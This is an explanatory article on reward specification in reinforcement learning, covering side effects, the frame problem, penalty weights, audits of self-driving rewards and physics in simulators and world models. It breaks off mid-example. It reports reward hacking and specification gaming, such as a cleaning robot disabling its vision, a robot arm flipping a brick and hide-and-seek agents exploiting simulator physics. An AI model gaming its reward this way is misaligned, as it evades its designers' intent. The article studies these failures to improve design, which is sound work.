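# Reward specification with prior knowledge in reinforcement learning: combining common sense with task goals

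## What does a reward for a task leave unsaid?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it a high total of a numerical reward. Reward specification means turning what a designer wants from the agent into a rule for assigning that reward. The rule usually covers the task, such as cleaning a floor or delivering a parcel. It seldom covers the background knowledge a person would apply without thinking, such as that vases break and that nobody wants a scratched wall. Adding this prior knowledge is harder than it looks because of the way the agent learns.

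### States, actions and return

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, define by its states, actions, transition probabilities, reward function and discount factor. For example, an owner might tell a household robot to carry a box across a room. A state describes the room at one moment, including where the robot stands, where the box is, and whether the vase on the floor in between is whole. An action is something the robot can do next, such as step to the left. The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state after the robot acts, so they describe the physics of the room. The reward function gives the robot a number for each step. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not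 on how the robot got there.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. One run of the task from start to finish is an episode, and the return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards shrunk by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Training changes the policy to maximize the expected return. Events in the room count for or against a policy only through their effect on that return.

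### Why an omission amounts to indifference

Suppose that the designer gives the robot a reward of 50 for arriving with the box and subtracts 1 for every step. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) uses the same numbers in several of its small test environments. The straight route takes 8 steps and goes through the vase, while the detour takes 10. Without discounting, the straight route returns 42 and the detour 40, so a robot that maximises return breaks the vase for a gain of 2. It would do the same if the vase were a museum piece, or if there were a hundred vases in the way, because the reward does not depend on what happens to vases. Replacing the step penalty with discounting does not help, since discounting also favours speed. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 50 is worth about 46.6 if it comes at the eighth step and about 45.7 at the tenth.

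The reward neither favors nor penalizes breaking the vase itself. If both routes took 8 steps, they would earn the same reward, and whether the vase survived would depend on accidents of training. But exact ties are rare in a large environment. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), from which later papers took the robot, the box and the vase, warns that an agent might cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage for the task at hand".

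A designer who thinks of the vase beforehand can add a negative reward for breaking it. Amodei and colleagues argue that a room holds many kinds of "vase", including the electrical socket a robot can short out and the walls it can damage, and that nobody may be able to list them all. In their view, the designer's mistake is to write a reward for "perform task X" when the intention was closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". The result is a negative side effect, meaning an unwanted change to the world that the task did not require.

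More training would not solve this problem. Amodei and colleagues classify it as a case of a wrong objective, which leads to harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. They put reward hacking in the same category. In reward hacking, an agent scores highly on the written reward in a way its designer did not want, as when a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess disables its own vision. That robot leaves its job undone, whereas the robot with the box does its job but causes damage in a part of the room that the reward never measured.

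In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observe that the things an agent should not do far outnumber the things it should, and that people forget to specify them because the environment already satisfies those preferences. The vase is intact because the people who live there walk around it, and they have never needed to mention it. As Amodei and colleagues argue, the existing state of a room may reflect what people want, so a disturbance is more likely to undo something than to improve it. This gives some reason to expect changes the reward doesn't score to be bad on average, rather than neutral. A human helper supplies the unstated preferences without being asked, much as law and custom supply terms missing from a written contract, but the robot has only the sum of its rewards to guide it.

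### The frame problem

In a footnote, Amodei and colleagues compare the difficulty to the frame problem, which researchers in logic-based artificial intelligence encountered in the late 1960s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with two rules: painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving an object gives it a new position. Someone takes a red object in the house, paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Using classical logic, we can conclude from the two rules that the object is in the garden but not that it is blue, because the rules don't exclude the possibility that moving it changed its colour.

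The obvious fix is to add "frame axioms", which state what each action does not change. For example, moving an object does not change its colour, and painting it does not change its position. Most actions leave most properties unchanged, so a domain with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N of these axioms, or nearly 2,000 for 20 actions and 100 properties. Logicians instead looked for a general default, the "common sense law of inertia", under which an action is assumed to leave a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express a rule with an open-ended set of exceptions, and developing alternatives was a long and difficult process, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

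Shah and colleagues extend the comparison to rewards. A reward function is likely to cover the task but omit what they call the frame properties, that is, what the agent should not do. The comparison holds for the burden of writing everything down, but not for the remedy. The law of inertia concerns what does happen when someone acts, and a robot's simulator already handles this. When the box moves, the wallpaper keeps its colour without any axiom. The counterpart for rewards would be a rule that the agent *should* leave everything outside the task as it was, and people often do not want that. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) compare breaking a vase with breaking eggs for an omelette. A robot can avoid the vase by taking a little longer to cross the room, but it cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. Both breakages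 are irreversible, and the physics of eggs and vases does not determine which one is acceptable.

### Facts and preferences

Common sense about a room includes both facts and preferences. It is a fact that solid objects do not pass through each other. This may be false in a given simulator if a programmer gets the collision code wrong, but the agent cannot choose whether to obey it. Not pushing the box into the wall is a preference, which the agent can respect or break because the simulator allows the push. Everyday speech mixes the two. "Vases are fragile" describes how vases behave, but to somebody carrying a box it is also a request for care. An agent can learn how vases behave by watching what happens to them, but the transitions it observes do not contain the request.

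One environment in *AI Safety Gridworlds* separates a fact about the world from a preference about it. The agent moves on a grid towards a goal cell, and a box stands in its way. Stepping onto the box's cell pushes the box one cell further if the cell beyond is empty; otherwise the move fails. The simulator enforces this fact. The preference is that the box should stay where the agent could still move it back, which means taking a slightly longer path and pushing the box to the right instead of down into a corner. Leike and colleagues put this preference only into a second score, hidden from the agent. It equals the reward, minus 5 if the box ends up against a continuous wall or minus 10 if it ends up in a corner. They trained two deep reinforcement learning algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to earn high reward but did badly on the hidden score,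 because they ignored whether the box could be moved back. Leike and colleagues expected this, since neither algorithm has any mechanism for pursuing a score it never receives. The experiment is therefore better read as a demonstration of the gap between reward and preference than as a discovery about the two algorithms.

A robot can cause damage even when imperfect learning is not to blame. In an example from Shah and colleagues, a robot plans with a correct model of its small world, where a vase stands on the way to a purple door. The reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, including the number of broken vases. When the reward puts weight only on the door, the best plan goes straight over the vase. The robot's model covers what will happen to the number of broken vases, but that number has zero weight in the reward.

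So knowing a fact gives an agent no reason to respect a preference, and experience alone does not supply one. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent that copes badly with its environment loses reward, so training can correct the problem, but an agent with a faulty reward function has no incentive to repair it. Better knowledge can even make matters worse. A robot that mistook the vase for a fixed post would walk around it, but once it learned that vases topple, it would knock the vase over to save two steps.

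The distinction between missing facts and missing preferences matters because the remedies differ. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) collects cases from deployed machines and attributes them all to incomplete knowledge, which includes both kinds. In Boston, self-driving cars that avoided obstacles stopped for seagulls that would not leave the street. The cars did not have the information that they could edge forward and startle the birds, and the problem went away once developers added it. A robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea also made a factual error when it mistook the hair of a woman asleep on the floor for dust and caught it. By contrast, a car that drives fast through a puddle and soaks people on the pavement may predict the splash perfectly. If its objective is travel time, driving through at speed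 is optimal, and a better model of water would not change that. The paper makes the same point about a robot that scratches a wall, which may observe the scratch without any indication that it is undesirable.

### Adding a second reward to the first

The most direct way to supply the missing preferences is to write them as a reward of their own. Glazer and colleagues assume that the full reward for any task splits into two terms:

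R_total(s, a, s′) = R_task(s, a, s′) + R_cs(s, a, s′)

The task reward covers what the agent should achieve, such as throwing out the garbage or mopping the floor, and it changes from task to task. The common-sense reward, R_cs, covers how the agent should behave during any task, and it stays the same. A household robot, for example, should move about safely, handle delicate objects with care, save electricity and close cupboard doors, whichever chore it is doing. The task reward will probably be fairly easy to write, since a computer vision model can check whether the job is complete. The common-sense reward is harder to write because it has to cover the wide variety of situations the robot might meet.

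In the example in the box, a common-sense reward of −5 for breaking the vase lowers the return of the straight route from 42 to 37, below the detour's 40, so the robot walks around the vase. With a reward of −1, the straight route returns 41, and the robot still breaks the vase. Adding the common-sense reward to the task reward gives every preference a numerical weight, and setting these weights by hand is difficult. Weights are useful, however, when a preference is a matter of degree. Glazer and colleagues, for example, want to discourage a robot from wasting energy without forbidding it to use any. Krakovna and colleagues note that a penalty can be large enough to outweigh the small gain from walking through a vase, yet small enough that a robot will still break eggs when the reward for an omelette is large.

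The split is still an assumption, and it fits some preferences better than others. Knocking over furniture is probably bad in a wide variety of tasks, as Amodei and colleagues say in proposing that agents learn a reusable side-effect term. But closing cupboard doors is the wrong habit for a robot whose task is to air the cupboards. Each term is also computed from a single step, so a rule such as "leave the door as you found it" works only if the state records how the door stood at the beginning.

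Background preferences can also enter in ways other than a hand-written reward term. A constraint limits behaviour separately from the reward, and no amount of task reward can make up for breaking it, as if breaking it carried a reward of minus infinity. An inferred preference may still become a term in the same sum, but the agent works it out from evidence, such as a vase that is still whole in a room where people have been walking about. A prior over policies leaves the reward unchanged and starts the agent from a policy that already tends to behave sensibly, with a limit on how much training on the task can change it.

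## Why is it hard to write common sense into the reward by hand?

A designer who writes a common-sense reward by hand usually subtracts a penalty for each behaviour the agent should avoid. With K such behaviours, the reward for a step becomes

R′(s, a) = R_task(s, a) − w₁I₁(s, a) − w₂I₂(s, a) − … − w_K I_K(s, a)

The indicator I_k equals 1 on a step where the agent shows behaviour k and 0 otherwise. The weight w_k is the amount each such step subtracts from the return. To use the formula, the designer needs a list of unwanted behaviours, a test that detects each one, and a weight for each. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual routine, in which an engineer decides how the agent should behave, writes a reward to match, trains an agent on it and checks the result. The engineer generally has to repeat the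 whole process, including the training, several times.

### Listing and detecting unwanted behaviour

Even for a familiar activity like driving, a reward might have to measure many things. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists eight: progress towards the destination, time on the road, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel use, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on the world outside the car, from cyclists to the climate. Regulators and companies use measures such as miles per collision, but these cover only distance and a count of one kind of bad event. People also disagree about how much each item matters, because passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators have different interests and driving customs vary by region.

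Each item on the list also has to become a test that a program can compute. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) ran into trouble at this stage in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, when they trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. A reward of 1 for a finished stack and 0 otherwise taught the arm nothing, because random movements almost never stack two bricks. They therefore added partial rewards, including 0.125 for bringing the fingers close to the first brick and 0.25 for grasping it. The program counted the brick as grasped if it was at least 3 cm above the table, on the assumption that the arm must then be holding it.

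In one version, the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick, and the arm collected the reward by flipping the brick. Presumably this raised the reference point high enough to count as a lift. The designers knew what they wanted, but they wrongly assumed that only a brick in the gripper could pass the height test.

These partial rewards were meant to speed up learning rather than enforce common sense, but a penalty for breaking a vase needs the same kind of test. If the program counts a vase as broken only when it no longer stands upright, a robot that chips the vase without knocking it over gets no penalty.

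### Choosing the weights

Even if the designer has listed everything and every test works, the weights can still be wrong, as in this small version of the robot, box and vase example. The robot gets a reward of 10 for delivering the box and loses 1 for each step, without discounting. The straight path takes 4 steps and breaks the vase, which adds a penalty p. The robot can also stay put, for a reward of 0.

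| Plan | Return if the detour takes 8 steps | Return if the detour takes 12 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight and break the vase | 6 − p | 6 − p |
| Take the detour | 2 | −2 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 |

With the 8-step detour, the robot gets a return of 2 for going around the vase and 6 − p for going through it, so any penalty above 4 protects the vase. With the 12-step detour, no penalty produces a clean delivery. The detour now returns −2 and staying put returns 0, so the robot breaks the vase when p is below 6 and stays put when p is above 6. Raising the penalty lowers the return of the straight path but doesn't change the return of the detour. To get a clean delivery, the designer also has to raise the reward for delivery above 12, so that the detour returns more than staying put. The penalty must then exceed 8, because the straight path's return is 8 higher than the detour's before the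 penalty.

The right penalty p therefore depends on the floor plan. A penalty of 5 protects the vase in the first room but not in the second, even though breaking it is equally bad in both. More generally, p has to exceed the reward the agent loses by taking the extra steps, and the delivery reward has to exceed what the agent loses over the whole detour.

In the first room, a designer could skip the calculation and set an enormous penalty, as long as the robot never slips. But if the detour carries a 10% risk of knocking the vase over, its expected return is 2 − 0.1p. The detour then beats the straight path only when p is above about 4.4, and beats staying put only when p is below 20. At a 30% risk, p must be between about 5.7 and 6.7, and once the risk reaches one in three, no penalty makes the detour the best choice.

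Agents perform worst at the start of training, so a penalty that suits a trained robot may teach an untrained one to stand still. Knox and colleagues discuss this problem in autonomous driving. With a heavy collision penalty, the algorithm may correctly learn that its current policy is too dangerous to drive, and then never get the practice it needs. They suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

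### What happens when the requirements multiply

With one vase, a designer can calculate the threshold by hand. Roy and colleagues tested up to three requirements at once in a simulated arena, as part of a project on video game characters. The agent's task reward was a small amount for progress toward a goal and a larger amount for reaching it. They also wanted the agent to keep a marker in view 90% of the time, stay off lava 99% of the time, and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. Each requirement had its own penalty, as in the formula above.

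For each weight they tried seven values, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the task reward. They trained a separate agent on each combination of weights for 3 million steps and tested it on 1,000 episodes. This required 7 training runs for one requirement, 49 for two and 343 for three.

When the only requirement was to look at the marker, all seven weights produced agents that met it, and many also navigated well. After Roy and colleagues added the lava, only two of the 49 agents met both requirements and did well at the task. One had weights of 0.10 and 2.0, the other 0.25 and 1.0. With all three requirements, none of the 343 agents succeeded.

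These searches differed in how much the requirements conflicted with the task, as well as in how many there were. Looking at a marker hardly interferes with walking to a goal, but the lava was much more in the way, which probably explains part of the fall in the share of successful runs. Suitable weights may also exist even though all 343 agents failed, because they could lie between the grid points and each combination had only one training run. Roy and colleagues point out that deep reinforcement learning algorithms are not guaranteed to find the best policy, so even a correct reward can produce a bad agent. An engineer cannot tell from a failed run whether the weights or the training caused the failure.

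The size of the search is easier to generalise. With seven values per weight, a fourth requirement would bring the total to 2,401 runs, and a fifth to 16,807. Tuning one weight at a time would avoid this growth, but the weights interact. Most of the marker weights that worked alone stopped working once the agent also had to avoid lava. Roy and colleagues use the experiment to argue for a constrained method, in which the designer states the required rates and the algorithm adjusts the weights during training.

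### Bonuses, penalties and the end of an episode

A designer can express the same wish as a penalty for breaking the vase or as a bonus for keeping it whole. The two can have very different effects on an agent that adds up rewards, because the agent often has some control over when the episode ends. Roy and colleagues, crediting earlier work by Kostrikov and colleagues, warn that an agent may prolong an episode to collect more bonuses, or end it sooner to escape further penalties.

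In the room with the 8-step detour, suppose the robot earns a bonus of 2 for every step on which the vase is whole. After the step penalty, it gains 1 for each of these steps. If it takes the detour at once, it earns 8 for the steps and 10 for the delivery, a return of 18. But if an episode can last 100 steps, the robot can earn 110 by wandering around and delivering the box on the last step, which keeps the vase safe but makes the owner wait far longer for the box.

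A penalty meant to stop the robot from standing still can lead it to harm itself instead. Suppose the designer subtracts 1 from the reward at each time step, whether or not the robot moves. Waiting out a 100-step episode then returns −100, so the robot prefers even the 12-step detour, which returns −2. But if there is a staircase one step away and a fall ends the episode, the robot will choose to fall, because falling returns −1.

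In a similar failure within a single episode, one of Popov and colleagues' agents picked up the brick but did not stack it, because stacking meant giving up the reward for holding the brick before the larger reward arrived. Knox and colleagues describe another common failure, in which an agent rewarded for progress moves in circles and repeatedly collects reward for the same progress without reaching the goal.

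### Rewards for self-driving cars

Knox and colleagues checked whether experienced researchers catch such mistakes before publication by reviewing 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving, most of them from leading conferences and journals in robotics and machine learning. They studied ten of the papers closely, usually in correspondence with the authors, and could calculate the necessary returns for nine. They drew up eight sanity checks. Failing any of the first four means that the reward has a flaw, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

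| Check | Problem | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving instead of its outcome, with no assurance that this is harmless | 13 of 19 used shaping; of those 13, Knox and colleagues studied 8 closely, and none gave such an assurance |
| Preference order | The reward ranks two drives differently from people | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
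| Risk tolerance | The reward favours driving at a crash rate people would reject | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes | Bad behaviour earns a trained agent more | No blatant case; one subtle case in a racing game |
| Missing outcomes | The reward omits something people care about | No count |
| Redundant terms | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | The designer tuned the reward to improve the agents' performance | All 8 whose authors described their process |
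| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the problem, such as the discount factor or when an episode ends | 9 of 10 |

To check whether reward functions rank outcomes as people do, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions they checked gave the car that crashes a higher return.

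It is easy to write such a reward by accident. Suppose a car earns 1 per kilometre on a 100-kilometre trip and pays a penalty c for a crash. Crashing halfway returns 50 − c and staying parked returns 0, so with any penalty below 50 the crash scores higher. A penalty of 100 fixes this comparison but still tolerates a great deal of risk. If the car finishes its trip with probability q and otherwise crashes halfway, driving and parking have equal expected returns when

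100q + (1 − q)(50 − 100) = 0

This gives q = 1/3, so the reward favours driving even for a car that crashes on 60% of its trips. For a break-even point of one crash in 10,000 trips, the designer would need a penalty of about 1,000,000. Few people would arrive at that number by judging how bad a crash is compared with a kilometre of progress.

Knox and colleagues calculated such break-even points for the nine published rewards and compared them with rough estimates of how often people crash. Under the strictest of the nine, a car would still score higher by driving than by parking even if it crashed 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States.

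These figures describe the written rewards, not how the trained cars drove. The calculation leaves out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training, and one of the nine rewards came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. The papers were research on learning algorithms rather than attempts to prepare cars for the road. Still, the errors are too large for these details to explain.

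The findings on shaping bear most directly on common sense because many of the shaping terms encoded advice a driving instructor might give, such as staying near the centre of the lane, keeping a distance from other vehicles, avoiding lane changes or steering straight. This advice is usually good, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues recommend rewarding the outcomes people care about and letting the agent choose how to achieve them. If fuel cost and collisions both matter and are weighted correctly, any trade between them that raises the reward also improves the drive overall, whereas trading safety for a better lane position can make the whole drive worse. By this standard, the reward should penalise breaking a vase rather than coming within a metre of it, because keeping that distance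 will sometimes be the wrong choice.

### Tuning by trial and error

In all eight of the driving papers that describe how the reward was designed, the researchers adjusted terms and weights until the agent behaved acceptably. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 24 practitioners at two large companies and two American research universities how they had designed their most recent reward. Twenty-two had refined it by trial and error. Eighteen judged their rewards by watching the trained agent, and only six plotted the return.

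The survey also appears to be the source of a claim that 89% of practitioners find their rewards suboptimal, but its answers do not support that figure. Respondents reported whether they had seen suboptimal *behaviour* after training, and they could tick several answers. Four of the 24 answered no, so at most 20 (83%) had seen it. The 89% may be a share of ticks rather than people, since 31 of the 35 ticks were for some form of yes. Of those 31, 11 were for changing the learning algorithm or its settings, not the reward. The survey is good evidence, though from a small sample, that tuning by hand is common, but weaker evidence about how often the reward itself is at fault.

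Trial and error has a less obvious problem, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting. A reward is overfitted if it does better than some alternative in the setting where the designer tested it, but worse across the range of algorithms and settings people might use it with. They studied this in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should stay fed for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step. A reward for this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty.

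Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11. With one reward, agents were fed for about 5,000 to 20,000 steps during training at the first discount factor, and about 87,000 to 102,000 at the second. A designer who tuned the four numbers under one setting would have learned almost nothing about which numbers were best under the other.

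Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, an hour to design a reward for this world and choose an algorithm. Sixteen (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least some positions of the food and water. Most of these rewards worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners but failed when they were far apart, much as a vase penalty can work with a short detour and fail with a long one. Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts. Of these, 15 (68%) had earlier tried and rejected a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. By a stricter measure, based on average performance across three algorithms, the share was 46%.

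The participants' comments suggest a reason for the errors. Most (83%) chose their numbers by asking how good or bad each situation was in itself. One gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being fed but thirsty, and 1 for being neither. These numbers are fairly sensible as judgements of single moments, but an agent that keeps drinking collects 0.3 on every step, and the best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink for the whole episode. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. Someone who sets a vase penalty by asking how bad a broken vase is makes the same mistake, because the agent chooses between plans by comparing their total rewards.

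The study used one small world and a one-hour session, so the percentages may not apply to engineers with months to work on a single robot. But participants had only four numbers to choose, and the task needed no hints because every available algorithm could learn from a reward given only for being fed. Even so, 97% of participants added something to that reward.

### People without training in AI

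Most owners of household robots will not be specialists. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, tested whether people without AI expertise could write rewards. They showed 15 participants videos of a robot moving a suitcase, an arm stacking blocks, and a self-driving car that had to pick up a passenger and charge its battery. Participants then tried to specify what they had seen, once as a goal (a list of facts that should be true at the end) and once as a table of scores for facts and actions.

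Rani and colleagues expected goals to be easier than rewards, but 47% of the rewards produced the behaviour in the video, compared with 18% of the goals. Participants often listed facts that were true only partway through, such as the robot holding the suitcase, which made their goals impossible to achieve. When the researchers changed the videos to show which facts stopped being true, 73% of goals and 67% of rewards were correct, though only five people took part. In another version, where participants scored facts without reference to actions, 67% of both goals and rewards were correct. Writing a reward still took about 1.8 times as long as writing a goal and felt like more work, and 87% of participants in the main study found goals easier.

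The result is encouraging about people's ability to handle numbers, but the study removed most of what makes common sense hard to write down. Each task had six or seven facts and four or five actions, the form listed all of them, and nothing happened by chance. Participants had also just watched the behaviour they had to specify. They did not have to think of the vase themselves or predict what the robot would do in a different room. Even so, more than half of the rewards in the main study were wrong. Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary for similar reasons.

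### How far expertise and better search help

More experience and better methods could prevent some of these mistakes. A grid search is about the most wasteful way to choose weights, and an experienced engineer would rule out most of the 343 combinations in advance. Roy and colleagues accept that expert knowledge and other search strategies can partly relieve the burden, and Popov and colleagues provide good evidence for this. They repaired their reward by adding terms that grew as the fingers approached the first brick and as the held brick approached the second, and the arm then learned the whole task. They also used their knowledge of the task without putting it into the reward, by starting practice episodes at points along successful attempts. The simple reward of 1 for a finished stack was then enough.

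Some errors are also easy to catch. Comparing the returns for a crash and a parked car takes a few lines of arithmetic and no training, and it would have exposed the error in seven of the nine driving rewards. In the vase example, writing down the three returns shows that no penalty will help with the 12-step detour.

Better search is more limited because it needs a score to optimise. Roy and colleagues could tell good agents from bad ones because they had already set target rates of 90% and 99%. A designer without such targets has to watch the agents and judge them, as most of the surveyed practitioners did, and faster search only produces more agents to watch. A language model can now speed up the process further by proposing the reward terms and weights, but a person still has to judge whether the result is good.

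Tuned weights may also stop working when something else changes. Booth and colleagues recommend that designers write two rewards, a fixed one that states the problem and an adjustable one that helps the agent learn, so that changing the second does not change the first unnoticed. Knox and colleagues would have designers revise the problem statement after observing an agent only when the observations reveal something about what people want from the task. Both suggestions make errors easier to notice, but the designer still has to write the problem statement.

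Above all, neither experience with weights nor a better search procedure can add a penalty that the designer left out. All 343 runs varied the penalties for three behaviours that Roy and colleagues had already thought of. Roy's later thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), concludes that no solution is universal and that designers have to choose their tools to suit each application. A handful of carefully checked penalties may be enough for a robot in a narrow and well-understood workplace, but a household robot will meet objects and situations that its designer never considered and so wrote no penalties for.

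## Should knowledge of physics go into the reward or somewhere else?

A designer can shorten the list of penalties by putting some background knowledge elsewhere, and physics is the obvious candidate. For example, two solid objects cannot occupy the same space. A designer could build this fact into the simulator where the agent practises, or into a learned model that predicts the results of the agent's actions. The designer could also use it to guide extra rewards that speed up learning, or add a penalty for violating it to the training objective. The best place depends on which parts of the system could violate this fact. A real robot cannot push its hand through a solid table, whatever the reward, but a simulator or a learned model may let the hand through.

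### Agents that exploit simulator errors

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among walls, ramps and movable boxes. At each time step, the hiders received a reward of 1 if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, the seekers learned to use a ramp to get in, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place at the edge of the play area.

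The researchers expected the contest to end there. But after about 380 million games, the seekers began using a locked ramp to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. A person standing on a box cannot drag it, because their feet push the box backwards as hard as their hands pull it forwards. The simulator, however, let agents apply a force to themselves whether or not they were on the ground, and a box moved with any agent holding it.

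Box surfing came from the way the researchers had defined movement. Other exploits involved contact physics, the part of a physics engine that keeps solid objects apart. According to the technology site Packt Hub, hiders used it to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers learned to launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. OpenAI said that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine. The reward did not discourage these exploits, since a seeker that spots a hider after an impossible leap earns the same reward of 1 as one that walks round a corner.

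Correcting the contact code is a better way to stop the hiders from removing ramps than adding a penalty. The correction makes the move itself fail, so the hiders gain nothing by trying it, whatever the other rewards are. It also applies to every other task in the same simulator. Only 144 of a game's 240 steps carried reward, because the first 96 were preparation time. If removing a ramp kept the hiders out of sight for a whole game when the seekers would otherwise have seen them at every step, their return would rise from −144 to 144. A single penalty for a missing ramp would have to exceed 288 to outweigh that gain. It would also need a reliable test for missing ramps, and it would not prevent the seekers' launches.

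The same game contained a rule that did suit the reward. Baker and colleagues gave agents −10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square. Packt Hub reports that without a penalty for leaving, hiders in rare cases learned to take a box and run with it endlessly. Running away spoils the game without breaking any law of physics, so the rule against it expresses a preference of the designers.

An impossible move usually matters little in a video game, but a policy that relies on one will fail on a real robot, and nobody can make a simulator exact. For robots that handle objects, *ConCent* (2026) addresses this problem by fitting the simulated contacts to a single real demonstration, then restricting the policy to behaviour that agrees with those contacts. The rest of the simulated physics can stay somewhat wrong because the policy does not depend on it. On tasks such as inserting one part into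 another, policies trained without the restriction did not transfer reliably to the real robot.

### Learned models with physics built in

Some agents practise inside a world model, a program that learns from data to predict the next state from the current state and an action. A general-purpose neural network has no built-in notion of solidity, so it must learn from examples that a hand stops at the floor. The agent's policy trains on the model's predictions, so prediction errors can mislead it much as simulator errors can.

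A physics-informed model contains part of the mechanics from the start and learns the rest. Xing, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DynaMimic*, used such a model to train a humanoid robot with 29 motorised joints to copy recorded human movements. One of these movements was getting up from the floor. If the robot straightens its elbow while its palm is on the floor, its torso rises, but if the palm is in the air, the same action mostly moves the arm. In an earlier method called SuperMimic, a network predicted the next state directly, so it had to learn both the contact forces and their effect on the whole body. DynaMimic's network learns mainly the forces. For every 20 milliseconds of movement, the model works in three steps:

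1. The network predicts the force and the twisting moment on each of 15 body parts that might bear weight. It also predicts a correction for effects that the equations omit, such as friction in the joints.
2. Fixed formulas convert the network's raw outputs into forces that a floor could exert.
3. The standard equations of motion, with the robot's known masses and joints, turn these forces into the next position and velocity.

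For the vertical force on a body part, the formula in the middle step is

F_z = mg · log(1 + e^(u − 2))

where u is the network's raw output and mg is the robot's weight. The logarithm is positive for every u, so the floor can push but never pull. Another formula limits the sideways force to the friction coefficient times F_z, which prevents a hand that barely touches the floor from pushing hard against it sideways.

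These formulas only partly build in solidity, because they do not guarantee that the floor pushes hard enough to stop a falling hand. The network has to learn the strength of that push from contact forces recorded in a simulator, where the correct force for a body part touching nothing is zero.

Across 60 recorded movements, DynaMimic reduced the average error in joint position by 18.6% compared with SuperMimic. The average error fell from 66.15 to 56.28 millimetres on obstacle courses and from 141.88 to 126.57 millimetres on a second set of terrains. The policies also worked on a physical robot, which got up from the floor, turned a cartwheel and vaulted over a box. Even with the mechanics built in, Xing and colleagues kept some preferences in the reward, which penalised jerky actions and movements beyond the joint limits.

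*PIN-WM* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) builds in the solidity of objects more directly. Its model is a rigid-body simulator with rules for contact and friction, so only an object's physical properties, such as mass, friction and bounciness, have to be learned. The robot gives the object a few random pushes, and the program adjusts these properties until its simulated images match the camera's. Because the estimates are never perfect, Li and colleagues then trained the policy in many slightly altered copies of the model. The real robot succeeded in 75% of attempts at a pushing task and 65% at flipping an object over, without further real-world training.

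Built-in physics can also be wrong. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, concludes that built-in physics helps a model cope with unfamiliar situations when the assumptions hold and the physical properties are known or measurable. But contact forces change abruptly, friction is hard to estimate, and soft materials are hard to describe with a few numbers. A rigid-body model, for example, may work well for a wooden block but badly for a cushion. The survey therefore recommends combining built-in physics with learning from data.

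### Using physics to speed up learning

Even in a perfectly accurate simulator, an agent has to learn by trial and error that it can't move through solid objects. It may walk into a wall thousands of times before it finds the door. A designer who knows where the wall is can add rewards that guide the agent towards the door. This is called reward shaping. However, the agent may learn to pursue the added rewards instead of the task.

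This happened to Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They rewarded the agent for progress towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

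Klassen reproduces the problem with a bicycle that moves along a short row of positions. Each move gives a reward of -1, reaching the goal gives 100, and rewards are not discounted. The designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal.

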